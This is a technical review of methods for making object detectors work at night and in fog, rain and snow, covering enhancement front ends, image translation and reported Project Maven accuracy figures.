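# Adapting object detectors to night, fog, rain and snow: methods, measured gains and risks in military use

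## Why detectors trained on clear days fail at night and in bad weather

An object detector is a computer-vision model that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each box a class, such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score. Driver-assistance systems use detectors to find pedestrians, and armed forces use them to find vehicles in drone video and satellite images. Most training images show clear daylight. A detector trained on such images often loses much of its accuracy after dark or in fog, rain and snow, even when a person would have little trouble with the same image. Since the late 2010s, researchers, most of them working on self-driving cars, have proposed various remedies, but they disagree about how well these work.

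### What a detector computes

A modern detector is a neural network. Its early layers turn pixels into features, which are grids of numbers that respond to simple patterns such as edges and patches of texture. Later layers combine these into features that respond to wheels, windows or whole outlines. The network uses the features to compute many candidate boxes, each with a score for every class, and a final step deletes any box that largely duplicates a higher-scoring one. Faster R-CNN, the design used in much of the research on bad weather, first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies each region and corrects its boundaries.

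To train a detector, people first draw a box around every object of interest in thousands of images and name its class. The network then predicts boxes and classes for the same images. A loss function measures how far these predictions are from the human labels, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss. After many rounds, the weights fit the training images well. If none of those images contains fog, the procedure does not favour features that remain useful in fog.

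The network computes a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each box. On images like the training set, about four in five boxes scored 0.8 may be correct, if the developers have checked that the scores match the detector's accuracy. Nothing guarantees this match on other images, and in unfamiliar conditions a detector can give wrong boxes high scores. The system displays only the boxes that score above a threshold someone has chosen, such as 0.5.

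### AP50, the usual measure of accuracy

Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with human-drawn ones. The overlap of two boxes is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Under AP50 (average precision at 50% overlap, which some papers write as mAP@50), a box counts as correct if its class is right and this overlap is at least one half. The rule is fairly lenient, because a box of the right size still passes when it is shifted sideways by up to a third of its width.

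Suppose a test set contains four cars and a detector returns five boxes labelled "car". Researchers sort the boxes by confidence and go down the list. After each box, they calculate precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true cars found so far).

| Confidence | Matches a true car? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 | 1/4 |
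| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| 0.70 | no (false alarm) | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 0.40 | no (false alarm) | 3/5 | 3/4 |

The fourth car has no box, so it is a miss. Average precision is the mean, over all true cars, of the precision at the point where the detector finds each one, with zero for each miss: (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69, or 69 on the 0–100 scale most papers use. The full definition also smooths out dips in precision, which changes nothing in this example. Researchers repeat the calculation for each class and average the results, so a class with ten examples counts as much as one with ten thousand.

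In fog, the detector finds only two of the same four cars. It returns a correct box at 0.70, a false alarm at 0.65 and another correct box at 0.45. Average precision drops to (1 + 0.67 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.42. An operator with the threshold at 0.5 fares worse than that figure suggests, because the number of cars found falls from three to one. AP50 depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so it does not change when scores fall together and correct boxes drop below the threshold.

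### What darkness and weather do to the image

At night a camera collects less light, so random variation in the number of arriving photons is larger relative to the signal. With a hundredth of the light, the ratio of signal to this noise falls to a tenth. A longer exposure gathers more light but blurs whatever moves. Headlamps and street lights overload parts of the sensor and spread glare around them.

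Fog scatters light, and a simple formula describes the result for each pixel:

I = J · t + A · (1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

Here J is the colour the pixel would have in clear air, A the colour of the fog, d the distance to the object and β the density of the fog. The factor t is the share of the original contrast that reaches the camera. When β is 0.02 per metre, which means a visibility of about 150 metres, a car 20 metres away keeps 67% of its contrast and a car 100 metres away keeps 14%. Fog therefore removes the most contrast from distant objects, which already appear smallest in the picture.

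Rain adds streaks to the image and makes roads reflect lamps. Drops on the lens smear patches of the image. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that spray on the lens of a US drone boat could at times make its software lose track of a vessel. Falling snow covers parts of objects, and snow on the ground hides the texture and lower edges that a vehicle normally stands out against.

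Some of these effects destroy information, while others leave the object visible but change how it looks. If a drop of water covers the only pixels that showed a truck, no network can recover it from that frame. Changes in appearance cause a different problem. By day a car usually has a dark shadow under its body and a visible outline, and a network trained on daytime streets may come to depend on both. At night the shadow is gone and the car may be little more than two bright spots, which a person recognises easily but which were absent from the network's training data. In fog, filters that respond to strong edges respond weakly, so later layers receive values outside the range they were trained on. Normalisation layers, which rescale features by their mean and spread, can add to the error if they still use values stored from daytime images. The network can also detect vehicles that are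 not there, as when a reflection on wet asphalt activates features that by day indicated a vehicle. Adaptation may correct errors caused by changed appearance, but it can do little when the pixels never recorded the object.

### Source, target and the two reference points

Researchers call the conditions in which the labelled training images were taken the source domain, and the conditions in which the detector must work the target domain. In most of the work below, the source is clear daytime and the target is night, fog, rain or snow. Domain shift is the difference between the two that lowers accuracy. It also has causes other than weather. *Align and Distill* (Kay, Haucke and colleagues, 2024), which re-examines adaptation methods for detectors, gives the example of medical models that lose accuracy when a hospital uses different equipment.

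Kay and colleagues also describe the standard experiment. Researchers adapt a detector using labelled source images and unlabelled target images, and hold back the target labels for scoring. They then compare the adapted detector with two others. The source-only model is trained on source images alone and shows performance without adaptation. The oracle is trained with target-domain labels and serves as the upper reference point. If the source-only model scores 30 AP50 in fog, the oracle 50 and the adapted detector 45, adaptation has closed three quarters of the gap. This figure is meaningful only if all three use the same network and training settings, which Kay and colleagues found was often not the case. The oracle also gives a rough idea of how much information the weather has destroyed, since the errors that remain after training on labelled fog images are the ones adaptation is least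 likely to fix.

Most of the numbers come from a handful of public datasets. Cityscapes contains street scenes filmed from a car by day and in fair weather in 50 cities, most of them German. Detection studies use eight of its classes, all vehicles or people. Foggy Cityscapes is the same pictures with fog added by computer, using the formula above. This is convenient, but it is unclear how well results on it carry over to real fog. ACDC has about 4,000 real driving images, split among fog, rain, snow and night. BDD100K draws on 100,000 American driving videos tagged by weather and time of day, so researchers can train on clear days and test on nights. ExDark has about 7,000 low-light photographs, taken indoors and outdoors, of everyday objects in twelve classes.

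These are all civilian images, and nearly all were taken from about the height of a person or a car roof. They show no tanks or camouflage nets, and nobody in them is trying to hide. The physics of fog and sensor noise is the same for a military camera, but the amount of accuracy a given method recovers may differ.

### A military case: Project Maven

The US Department of Defense began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically, and later extended it to satellite images. Its first models had a domain shift unrelated to weather. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson, who has written a book on the programme, says developers repurposed models first trained on things like wedding cakes and bridal veils. Over battlefields, these models mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and a cloud for a school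 bus. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that even after some early successes in Somalia, Maven's detections there were wrong more than half the time, a precision below 50%. Manson said the detections also flickered, because the software assessed each video frame separately and could find an object in one frame but lose it in the next. Operators soon stopped using it.

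The models in use when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks, Manson said in the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). US staff gathered new satellite imagery and had contractors retrain the models overnight, partly on the long column of Russian armour trying to reach Kyiv.

The accuracy figures people still quote appeared two years later. York (2024), in *NYT*, an article for the Kyiv Independent, reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so closer to 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow. York took these numbers from Manson's Bloomberg report on the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which tested Maven in live-fire exercises. Other accounts differ slightly. The newsletter article *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* gives the same 60% and 84% for "objects" instead of tanks,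 and adds that the training data leaned towards deserts. Air Force Times, in March 2026, also referred to objects, and put the figure for bad weather or poor visibility below 30%.

A halving of accuracy in snow fits the driving research, but the figures support little more than that. They are not AP50, and these accounts omit how many images the test used and how it treated false alarms. They also give no separate figure for soldiers in snow, so it is unclear how much of the drop occurred because snow hid the tanks and how much because the model had seen mostly sand. The desert-heavy training data suggests that the second cause mattered. Concealment also makes detection harder in any weather. The director of a Ukrainian drone company told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged.

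The 2024 figures are also old, and later public accounts of Maven mostly measure speed. In a 2025 interview with The Cipher Brief, Vice Admiral Whitworth of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which was then producing Maven's vision models, said that delay had improved by 80% in a year. He gave no accuracy figure, but the interview does show how hard the task is, because the object in question fills about 0.02% of the field of view, which would be a patch some 20 pixels square in a high-definition video frame. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the wider software platform with letting about 20 people match a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the Iraq war, but it also gives no detection rate. Air Force Times was still relying on the 2024 numbers two years later, which suggests that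 the Pentagon had published nothing newer. The models have very probably improved since 2024, but their current performance in snow is not public.

### Four answers

One approach is to leave the detector unchanged and clean the image first. A separate program brightens the night frame or removes the haze, so the detector receives an image closer to those it was trained on. This requires no labelled images taken at night or in bad weather, but it adds computing time to every frame and assumes that an image that looks better to people is also easier for the detector.

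Developers can instead adapt the model before fielding it, usually by training it on labelled clear images together with unlabelled images of the target conditions. The heavy computing is done on servers, so the vehicle's computer has no extra work to do. But someone has to know where the detector will be used and obtain images from there, or from somewhere very similar, early enough to train on them.

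Test-time adaptation removes that requirement. The detector adjusts itself while it runs, using the images it is processing, so in principle it can cope with weather that nobody foresaw. But the vehicle's own computer has to do the extra computation, the conditions have to last long enough for the adjustment to take effect, and there are no labels for checking whether the model is getting better or worse.

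The last approach keeps the weights fixed in the field. Developers train the detector on as wide a range of conditions as they can collect or simulate, and replace it with a new release when it falls short. This approach needs the most data and central computing of the four, and the least computing on the vehicle. It works if the next conditions resemble something in the training set, or if the new release arrives in time. The overnight retraining for Ukraine is the closest example, and it depended on fresh satellite imagery and cooperation from cloud companies, including Microsoft and Amazon.

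## The case for cleaning the image before detection

Advocates of cleaning the image first leave the clear-weather detector unchanged and run each frame through a front end, a program that brightens or dehazes it, before detection. Developers can instead redraw daytime training images as night, but that changes the detector. In the simplest version of cleaning first, engineers connect an off-the-shelf enhancer to a pre-trained detector without tuning either to the other. *UG2+ Track 2* (2019), the report on a public benchmark for poor visibility, used this approach. *Improved Techniques for Learning to Dehaze and Beyond* (2018) had already noted that removing haze for human viewers and improving detection in haze are related tasks, but that progress on one often does not bring progress on the other.

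### How a front end brightens a dark image

Zero-DCE, a low-light enhancer that later papers often use for comparison, works like the curves tool in photo-editing software. Guo, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Zero-Reference Deep Curve Estimation for Low-Light Image Enhancement*, scale each pixel's brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and apply this formula:

new = old + α · old · (1 − old)

A positive α brightens the pixel, while pure black and pure white stay unchanged. The program runs the formula eight times in a row, and a small network sets a separate α, between −1 and 1, for every pixel, colour channel and pass. If α is 1, a pixel that starts at 0.10 reaches 0.19 after one pass, 0.34 after two and 0.57 after three. Because α varies across the image, a dark doorway can brighten while the lamp above it does not change.

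The network learns without the detector and without a well-lit version of the image to copy. Its loss function instead rewards general properties of a good photograph: small patches with an average brightness near 0.6, balanced colours, the same differences between neighbouring regions as in the original, and an α that changes smoothly.

Other enhancers use Retinex theory, which treats each pixel value as reflectance (how much light the surface returns) multiplied by illumination (how much light falls on it). They estimate a smooth map of the illumination, for instance from the brightest of the three colour channels at each pixel, and divide the image by it. A surface that returns half the light and receives a tenth of daylight has a pixel value of 0.05, and dividing by 0.1 recovers the reflectance of 0.5. The division also amplifies sensor noise, so an error of 0.01 in the dark pixel becomes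 an error of 0.1.

### How a front end removes haze

Dehazing programs often reverse the fog formula from the previous section, I = J · t + A · (1 − t). The camera supplies only the foggy pixel, I, so the program must estimate the fog colour, A, and the share of contrast that survives, t, before solving for the clear pixel, J.

A classic method, the dark channel prior, uses a regularity of clear outdoor photographs: almost every small patch contains a pixel that is close to zero in at least one colour channel. If the darkest value in a foggy patch is well above zero, the method attributes the excess to fog. Suppose the brightest haze in the picture suggests A = 0.8, and the darkest value in a patch is 0.6. Then t = 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25. For a pixel in that patch with I = 0.65, the clear value is

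J = (0.65 − 0.8 · 0.75) / 0.25 = 0.20

The pixel was nearly as bright as the fog around it, and it now has the value of a dark car body. Dividing by 0.25 also multiplies any noise by four. If headlamps push the estimate of A up to 1.0, the same steps give t = 0.4 and J = 0.125, which is too dark.

### What an unchanged detector gains

The most favourable results come from papers that propose enhancers. Guo and colleagues tested a face detector trained on ordinary photographs, using 6,000 night-time images from DARK FACE, a dataset of people in dark streets. Its precision rose considerably when Zero-DCE or one of several other enhancers brightened the images first. *Unifying Amplitude-Phase Coupling and Reliable Endogenous Priors for Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) reports a similar test with a newer enhancer and a YOLOv8 detector trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs.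 Detection on a random tenth of ExDark improved in very dark scenes and in high-contrast ones, again without retraining the detector.

Liu, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Image-Adaptive YOLO for Object Detection in Adverse Weather Conditions*, obtained much weaker results with enhancers they had not designed. They trained a YOLOv3 detector on clear images only and tested it on images cleaned by each of two dehazing networks. In synthetic fog, AP50 rose from 31.1 to 57.4 with one network and 58.2 with the other. On 4,322 photographs of real haze, it rose from 28.8 to 30.2 and 31.4. The synthetic fog followed the haze equation exactly, with the same atmospheric light (A) in every image, whereas real haze is uneven and glows around lamps. *Illumination Controllable Dehazing Network based on Unsupervised Retinex Embedding* (2023) tested several dehazers on the same real photographs with a newer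 detector, and some lowered its accuracy.

Liu and colleagues found that enhancing dark images with Zero-DCE lowered the unchanged detector's score from 36.4 to 34.4 on ExDark and from 45.9 to 33.6 on artificially darkened photographs. It is not obvious why the same enhancer helped on DARK FACE. One possible reason is that ExDark includes twilight scenes, where extra brightness helps a detector less but the enhancer's side effects can do just as much harm.

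### Why a better-looking image can be worse for the detector

Brightening an image also amplifies its noise. Two neighbouring pixels on a plain wall might have values of 0.10 and 0.11 only because of random variation. Three passes of the Zero-DCE curve with α at 1 raise them to 0.57 and 0.61, almost quadrupling the gap. A daytime photograph of the wall would have the same brightness with much less speckle, and a network that responds to fine texture may respond to the speckle.

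Learned enhancers can also add or destroy detail. *Towards Perfection* (2025) shows an ExDark image in which the detector labelled crumpled paper as a cat after three different enhancers had processed the image. *Rethinking Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) describes enhancers that whiten parts of DARK FACE images or damage their structure, which may make faces harder to locate.

Even without visible flaws, an enhanced image is unlike the detector's training data. *Trash to Treasure* (2023) argues that it resembles neither ordinary dark photographs nor ordinary well-lit ones, so enhancement replaces one domain shift with another. *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026), a review, reports supporting results on HazyDet, a set of hazy drone images. Dehazers prone to artefacts cut AP by 3 to 8 points when the detector had trained on clear images, but the choice of dehazer mattered much less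 once the detector had trained on dehazed images. Retraining therefore reduces the new shift, but the approach was attractive because it left the detector unchanged.

### Enhancers trained through the detector's loss

Developers can train an enhancer to lower the detector's errors rather than to make images look better to people. Liu and colleagues did this with IA-YOLO, which has six adjustable filters: defogging, white balance, gamma, contrast, tone and sharpening. A small network takes a reduced copy of the image and predicts 15 settings for the filters, including how strongly to remove fog. Every filter is differentiable, meaning that a small change in a setting changes the output smoothly, so the training procedure can trace the detector's loss back through the filters and adjust the network that sets them. Some of the resulting images look noisier to a person, but the edges of objects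 stand out more.

IA-YOLO scored 37.1 in real haze and 40.4 on ExDark, against 28.8 and 36.4 for the clear-weather detector. Some of this gain came from training on a mix of clear images and artificially fogged or darkened ones, since a plain YOLOv3 trained the same way scored 30.8 and 37.0. The filters account for most of the gain, but Liu and colleagues trained them together with the detector, so the result is evidence for a new detector with built-in filters. *ERUP-YOLO* (2024) later simplified the filters and reports higher accuracy than earlier systems of this type.

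*You Only Look Around* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces YOLA, which computes features that stay the same when the light changes and doesn't try to produce a pleasant picture. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have red values of 0.4 and 0.2 and blue values of 0.1 and 0.2. The cross ratio, (0.4 · 0.2) / (0.2 · 0.1), is 4. With a tenth of the light, all four values fall to a tenth and the ratio is still 4. YOLA learns many filters with this property by training on the detector's loss, and feeds their output to the detector together with the original image. The method assumes that neighbouring pixels receive the same light, which is not true at the edge of a headlamp beam. *FRBNet* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a term for such local highlights and filters the ratios by spatial frequency to suppress gradual changes in brightness across the image and keep edges.

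Sun and colleagues also compared many front ends on two detectors, YOLOv3 and the newer TOOD. SMG, NeRCo, LightDiff and DarkIR are general image enhancers. FeatEnHancer combines features at several scales and, like YOLA and FRBNet, is trained through the detector's loss. The scores are AP50.

| Front end | ExDark, YOLOv3 | ExDark, TOOD | DARK FACE, YOLOv3 | DARK FACE, TOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
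| None | 71.0 | 72.5 | 54.8 | 57.0 |
| SMG | 68.5 | 71.5 | 52.4 | 56.3 |
| NeRCo | 68.5 | 71.8 | 53.0 | 56.8 |
| LightDiff | 71.3 | 72.9 | 57.4 | 58.7 |
| DarkIR | 68.2 | 72.0 | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| FeatEnHancer | 71.2 | 74.6 | 55.2 | 60.5 |
| YOLA | 72.7 | 75.2 | 56.3 | 63.2 |
| FRBNet | 74.9 | 75.4 | 57.7 | 65.1 |

Three of the four general enhancers lower both ExDark scores, while the detector-trained ones raise every score. Their gains are at most 3.9 points on ExDark and larger for TOOD on the small faces of DARK FACE. All these detectors had first trained on labelled dark images. That training probably matters more than any enhancer, because YOLOv3 without enhancement scores 71.0 here but 36.4 in the test by Liu and colleagues, where it had trained on clear images alone. The two set-ups also differ in other ways, including the number of classes, so the 35-point gap is only a rough indication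 of the training's effect.

The size of the harm also varies between experiments. Hong and colleagues found that SMG and NeRCo lowered YOLOv3's score on DARK FACE by about 11 points, and suspected that the enhancers had erased detail in small faces. Sun and colleagues, who divided the dataset differently, found a loss of about 2 points. Targets in military drone video are usually small, so the larger loss is a reason for caution, although DARK FACE shows civilians on streets.

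Results for segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel, are also mixed. Sun and colleagues list seven general enhancers that all score below the plain network on ACDC's night images. But *UDA-Restoration* (2026) cites an earlier system that gained 4.8 points on ACDC by putting a generative weather-removal module in front of a segmentation network with fixed weights.

### Choosing an enhancement for each image

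A dehazing step placed before the detector also processes clear images. *From Fog to Failure* (Kumar and Chadha, 2025) used a lightweight detector to find promising regions, dehazed them and passed the result to a heavier detector. This worked in fog but made detection worse in clear images. One remedy is to adjust the filtering to each image. *GDIP* (2022) runs several filters in parallel and learns how much weight to give each one.

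YOLO-DER (2025) chooses the enhancement inside the detector. A routing module summarises brightness, contrast and haze from the network's features, then blends several enhancement paths accordingly. Another module refines tone, contrast and detail. For cars alone, AP50 rose by 3.8 points on BDD100K, 2.3 on Foggy Cityscapes and 2.9 on ExDark, compared with a standard YOLOv12. The routing module added only 0.3 points on BDD100K when used without the other module, so it is less clear how much choosing the enhancement helps. YOLO-DER is also not a separate front end, since its developers trained the whole network on each dataset.

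*AMIEOD* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier, separate from the detector, to choose whether and how to enhance each image. For each training image, the method computes the detection loss on the original and three enhanced versions, and the classifier learns to predict from the image which version gives the lowest loss. Because the original is one of the four options, the classifier can leave a good image unchanged. *LAD-Enhancer* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to aerial images and names military surveillance as a possible use.

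### The delay, and CADENet's way around it

At 30 frames a second, a detector has 33 milliseconds to process each frame. Liu and colleagues measured 31 milliseconds for YOLOv3 alone on a data-centre GPU. IA-YOLO's filters added 13 milliseconds, and the two dehazing networks added 20 and 63. FRBNet, a lighter front end, adds less than one millisecond on a desktop GPU. Speed also depends heavily on the hardware. *Learning to Enhance Low-Light Image via Zero-Reference Deep Curve Estimation* (Li, Guo and Loy, 2021) reports that Zero-DCE++, a reduced version of Zero-DCE with about 10,000 weights, processes 1,000 images a second on a GPU but 11 on an ordinary processor. *Robust and Latency-Deterministic Edge Vision for Adverse Weather Perception Under Memory-Wall Constraints* (Tasi, Yang and Sun) notes that heavy memory traffic can also make the delay irregular on embedded GPUs.

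*CADENet* (Khairy and Elias, 2026) avoids delaying detection by running enhancement in parallel. A small, fast detector processes every raw frame in about 23 milliseconds, while a slower path estimates the weather, applies a matching filter and runs a larger detector on the result, which takes 90 to 160 milliseconds. The slower path's boxes arrive three to five frames late, so a tracker updates their positions, assuming each object kept its speed. When the quick weather estimate is uncertain, a background process identifies the weather using CLIP, a model that matches images with text. None of these parts requires retraining.

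The design solves the timing problem, but enhancement did little to improve detection. Khairy and Elias found that enhancing 1,327 images of fog, rain, sand and snow raised the larger detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall at one fixed confidence threshold, from 0.716 to 0.717. Detection improved on 334 images and worsened on 348. The score rose 2.3 points on snow and fell 0.8 on fog, partly because lamps in night scenes upset the estimate of A, as in the worked example above. With enhancement, the detector found 101 more labelled objects and produced 199 more boxes that matched no label, some of which may be real objects that the annotators could not see in the original images.

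### An unchanged detector in a changed system

A front end is practical for an organisation that has to approve a detector before use, because the weights that passed earlier tests stay unchanged. Operators can switch the front end off and return to the system they know, and developers can improve the dehazing without having to re-examine what the detector learned.

However, a detector's output depends on its input as much as on its weights, so the earlier tests cover only images that reach it unaltered. In CADENet, errors can also arise outside the detector. Its quick weather estimate was right for 97% of snow images but only 8.7% of fog images, most of which it classed as snow. The accuracy figures above do not include the effect of these errors, because Khairy and Elias gave the filters the correct weather label. CLIP is meant to catch such mistakes, but the comparison did not test whether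 it does. The rule for merging the two streams of boxes should favour the enhanced frame where the raw one is degraded. But the published formula gives a patch of uniform grey the highest reliability score, so it favours the raw frame in thick fog.

In one night-time fog image, the detector found every labelled object before enhancement and none afterwards, using the same weights both times. Testing the detector alone would not have revealed that failure. The approving body would therefore have to test the weather estimate, the filter, the detector and the merging step together, on clear images as well as degraded ones.

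The best accuracy figures do not fully support this argument for approval, because they come from IA-YOLO, YOLA, FRBNet and YOLO-DER, which all train the detector too. A compromise would be to hold an approved detector fixed and use its loss to train only the front end. This would require labelled images of bad weather, or realistic imitations of them, and the whole chain would still need testing.

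## The case for adapting before fielding by image translation and feature alignment

Supporters of adaptation before fielding accept that the detector has to change, but want the change finished before anyone approves it. They train it on labelled images taken in clear conditions, and add unlabelled images of the target conditions because drawing boxes around objects by hand is slow and expensive. The finished detector has fixed weights and no separate preprocessing stage, so a testing body can examine it as a single system.

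*FogDrive* (2026) introduces a synthetic driving dataset with several densities of fog and uses it to compare dehazing with training on fog. It tested a YOLOv8 detector trained on clear images, which received foggy images after dehazing, against separate YOLOv8 detectors trained on each fog level. The dehazers helped, but the fog-trained detectors did better at every density, and their lead grew as the fog thickened. In light fog they matched the clear-weather detector's score on clear images, and they fell modestly short of it only in dense fog. Even a modern dehazer fine-tuned on this fog only matched the dark channel prior, a dehazing method from 2009.

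The images used to train the fog-trained detectors had a correct label for every object because they were synthetic. Images of real fog come without labels, and image translation and feature alignment are two ways to train a detector without them.

### CycleGAN

Image translation redraws a labelled daytime picture as a night or foggy one. If every object stays in place, the original bounding boxes still fit, and developers can train a detector on the new picture without labelling it by hand. Almost nobody has photographs of the same street at noon and midnight with the same cars in the same positions, so the translation program has to learn without matched pairs.

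CycleGAN, which Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, needs only a collection of day images and a separate collection of night images. A generator network, G, turns a day image x into a night image G(x). A discriminator network, D, receives real and generated night images and estimates the probability that each is real. The two train against each other on an adversarial loss:

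L_adv = E[log D(y)] + E[log(1 − D(G(x)))]

Here y is a real night image and E means the average over images. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise this quantity and the generator's weights to lower it. If D gives a generated image a 10% chance of being real, the second term is log 0.9 = −0.11. If the generator improves until D can only guess, with a 50% chance for each image, the term falls to log 0.5 = −0.69.

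This loss only requires the output to look like some night image. A generator could turn a street with three cars into a convincing picture of an empty one at no cost. Zhu and colleagues therefore train a second generator, F, which turns night into day, and penalise any difference that remains after a round trip:

L_cyc = E[‖F(G(x)) − x‖] + E[‖G(F(y)) − y‖]

The double bars stand for the sum of absolute pixel differences. If G deletes a car, F has nothing to restore it from, so the loss rises. The penalty depends on the object's size, so the cycle loss gives small objects little protection. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an object differs from the road behind it by 0.3. Losing a car of 100 by 50 pixels adds 1,500 to the sum, while losing a distant pedestrian of 5 by 15 pixels adds about 23.

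### CUT

Translating an image from day to night and back works best when each day image corresponds to exactly one night image, but darkness removes information. A red car on an unlit street may come out black, and F can restore the red only as a guess or from faint traces that G left in the image. *Contrastive Learning for Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation* (Park, Efros and colleagues, 2020) introduced CUT, a method that keeps the adversarial loss but avoids translating back by replacing the cycle loss with a comparison of small patches.

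An encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, a vector. Let v be the vector of a patch in the generated image, v⁺ that of the patch at the same place in the original, and v₁⁻, v₂⁻ and so on those of other patches in the original. The contrastive loss is

ℓ = −log [ exp(v·v⁺/τ) / (exp(v·v⁺/τ) + Σ exp(v·vₙ⁻/τ)) ]

The product v·v⁺ measures similarity on a scale from −1 to 1, and the constant τ, set to 0.07, magnifies differences in similarity. The fraction is the probability of picking the right original patch from the candidates. If a generated patch of a car has a similarity of 0.8 to the original car patch and 0.5 to a patch of road, the probability is 0.99 and the loss is 0.01. If the generator paints over the car with road, the two similarities may swap, and the loss rises to 4.3. The generator can change colour and brightness as long as each patch can still be matched to its original.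 CUT also trains faster than CycleGAN, at 0.24 seconds per step against 0.40.

da Silva and Camargo Junior, in *Assessing the Impact of Fog on Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, used a CycleGAN to add fog to 9,900 images from BDD100K and trained YOLOv8 on the clear versions, the foggy versions or both. The scores are AP50.

| Training images | Tested on clear images | Tested on generated fog |
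|---|---|---|
| Clear | 67.8 | 11.4 |
| Foggy | 19.6 | 49.7 |
| Both | 65.9 | 47.9 |

Training on both clear and foggy images raised the detector's score by 36 points in fog and lowered it by 2 in clear weather. Training on fog alone made the detector perform badly in clear weather, so developers have to keep the original clear images in the training set. But the same generator produced the fog in both the training and test images, so the detector may have learned that generator's peculiarities as much as fog itself.

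Xiao's (2026) master's thesis, *Domain-Adaptive YOLOv9 for Foggy-Weather Object Detection Using Partial Spatial Self-Attention*, combined CUT with a change to the detector. CUT redrew Cityscapes images in the style of Foggy Cityscapes, and YOLOv9 trained on the results with the original boxes. An added module relates features from distant parts of the image, using only some of the feature channels to save computation. Both parts helped, and CUT gave the larger gain. The detector kept its one-stage structure, so the translation adds no computation in the vehicle. However, a formula generated the fog in Foggy Cityscapes, so CUT learned to imitate simulated fog.

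### Fog and rain from formulas

Developers can also apply the fog formula directly. They estimate the distance to every pixel, choose a fog density and colour, and compute the foggy image. Wu, Chi and colleagues (2026) did this for *UniDA3D*, a detector that locates objects in three dimensions from six cameras around a car. They estimated the distances with a neural network and randomly varied the fog's density and brightness from image to image. For rain, they scattered random specks over the image, smeared them into slanting streaks 7 to 15 pixels long and blended the streaks with the original image.

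Rendering doesn't move objects, so their boxes stay in the right place, but fog can hide the objects inside them. In the densest version of Foggy Cityscapes, where β is 0.02 per metre, a car 200 metres away keeps only 2% of its contrast. The car is still labelled, so the detector is trained to report a car in an almost uniform patch of grey. The rain method is incomplete because it adds streaks but leaves the road dry and the lens clean.

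Night is harder to render because the image has to show lamps switched on and lighting their surroundings. Wu and colleagues used UNIT, an earlier learned translator related to CycleGAN, to produce night images.

### Translation with diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by removing random noise in steps. The large ones have been trained on enormous collections of captioned pictures, so they can draw a plausible night street without having to learn how from a few thousand examples. In *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) adapted one of them, SDXL-Turbo, which needs only one step per image, to translate day images into night ones. They left most of its weights unchanged and trained small additions. Their method compares patches, as CUT does, but takes the vectors for the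 comparison from DINOv2, a separate vision network, because a diffusion model's own features may be too unstable. A further loss uses a detector to penalise translations that distort or remove pedestrians.

George and colleagues tested the synthetic night images with two pedestrian detectors on EuroCity Persons, a set of street scenes from European cities. They measured the miss rate, the share of pedestrians a detector fails to find, averaged over several false-alarm levels. Training on the synthetic images lowered the miss rate from 20% to 16% for Pedestron and from 19% to 18% for YOLO. Training on a full set of real, labelled night images gave 14% for Pedestron and 16% for YOLO, so translation closed two thirds of the gap for Pedestron and one third for YOLO. Adding real labelled images equal to a fifth of the synthetic set brought Pedestron to 14%, and adding a twentieth brought YOLO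 to 17%.

This is stronger evidence than most, because the test images were real and the comparison included a detector trained on real night labels. However, *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) tested several combinations of simulation, adversarial translation and diffusion on real weather images from ACDC, and the highest scores came from a version without diffusion. The paper calls its own high fog scores an anomaly, so the ranking deserves some caution.

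*RealWeather* (2026) changes the weather with driving world models, which are generators trained on driving footage, and controls them partly through written instructions. Its instruction for removing fog requires vehicles and pedestrians to keep their positions and areas hidden by fog to become plain sky, not new buildings. This wording suggests the developers expected the models to invent buildings. An instruction is a weaker safeguard than a loss because it doesn't measure whether the output complies.

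### When the picture changes and the labels do not

George and colleagues describe how translation can distort, displace or remove small objects, such as distant pedestrians. If a pedestrian is displaced or removed, the labelled box surrounds empty road, and training teaches the detector to report a person there. If the translator only blurs the pedestrian, the detector learns to accept a smudge as a person. Either error can add false alarms at night, and both are hard to spot in a few sample images because the overall picture may look excellent.

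Image translators also add objects that were not in the original scene. In *Bridging Day and Night*, Li, Tan and Tan (2026) show generated night scenes with tail lights and traffic signals that were absent from the daytime images. The adversarial loss encourages this because real night streets are full of red and white lights. The discriminator learns to treat these lights as part of the night style, so the generator can lower its loss by adding more of them. The added lights have no bounding boxes, so training counts them as background. The detector therefore learns to ignore lamps, although a pair of them may be all that is visible of a car at night. Li and colleagues found that such images can make detection significantly worse.

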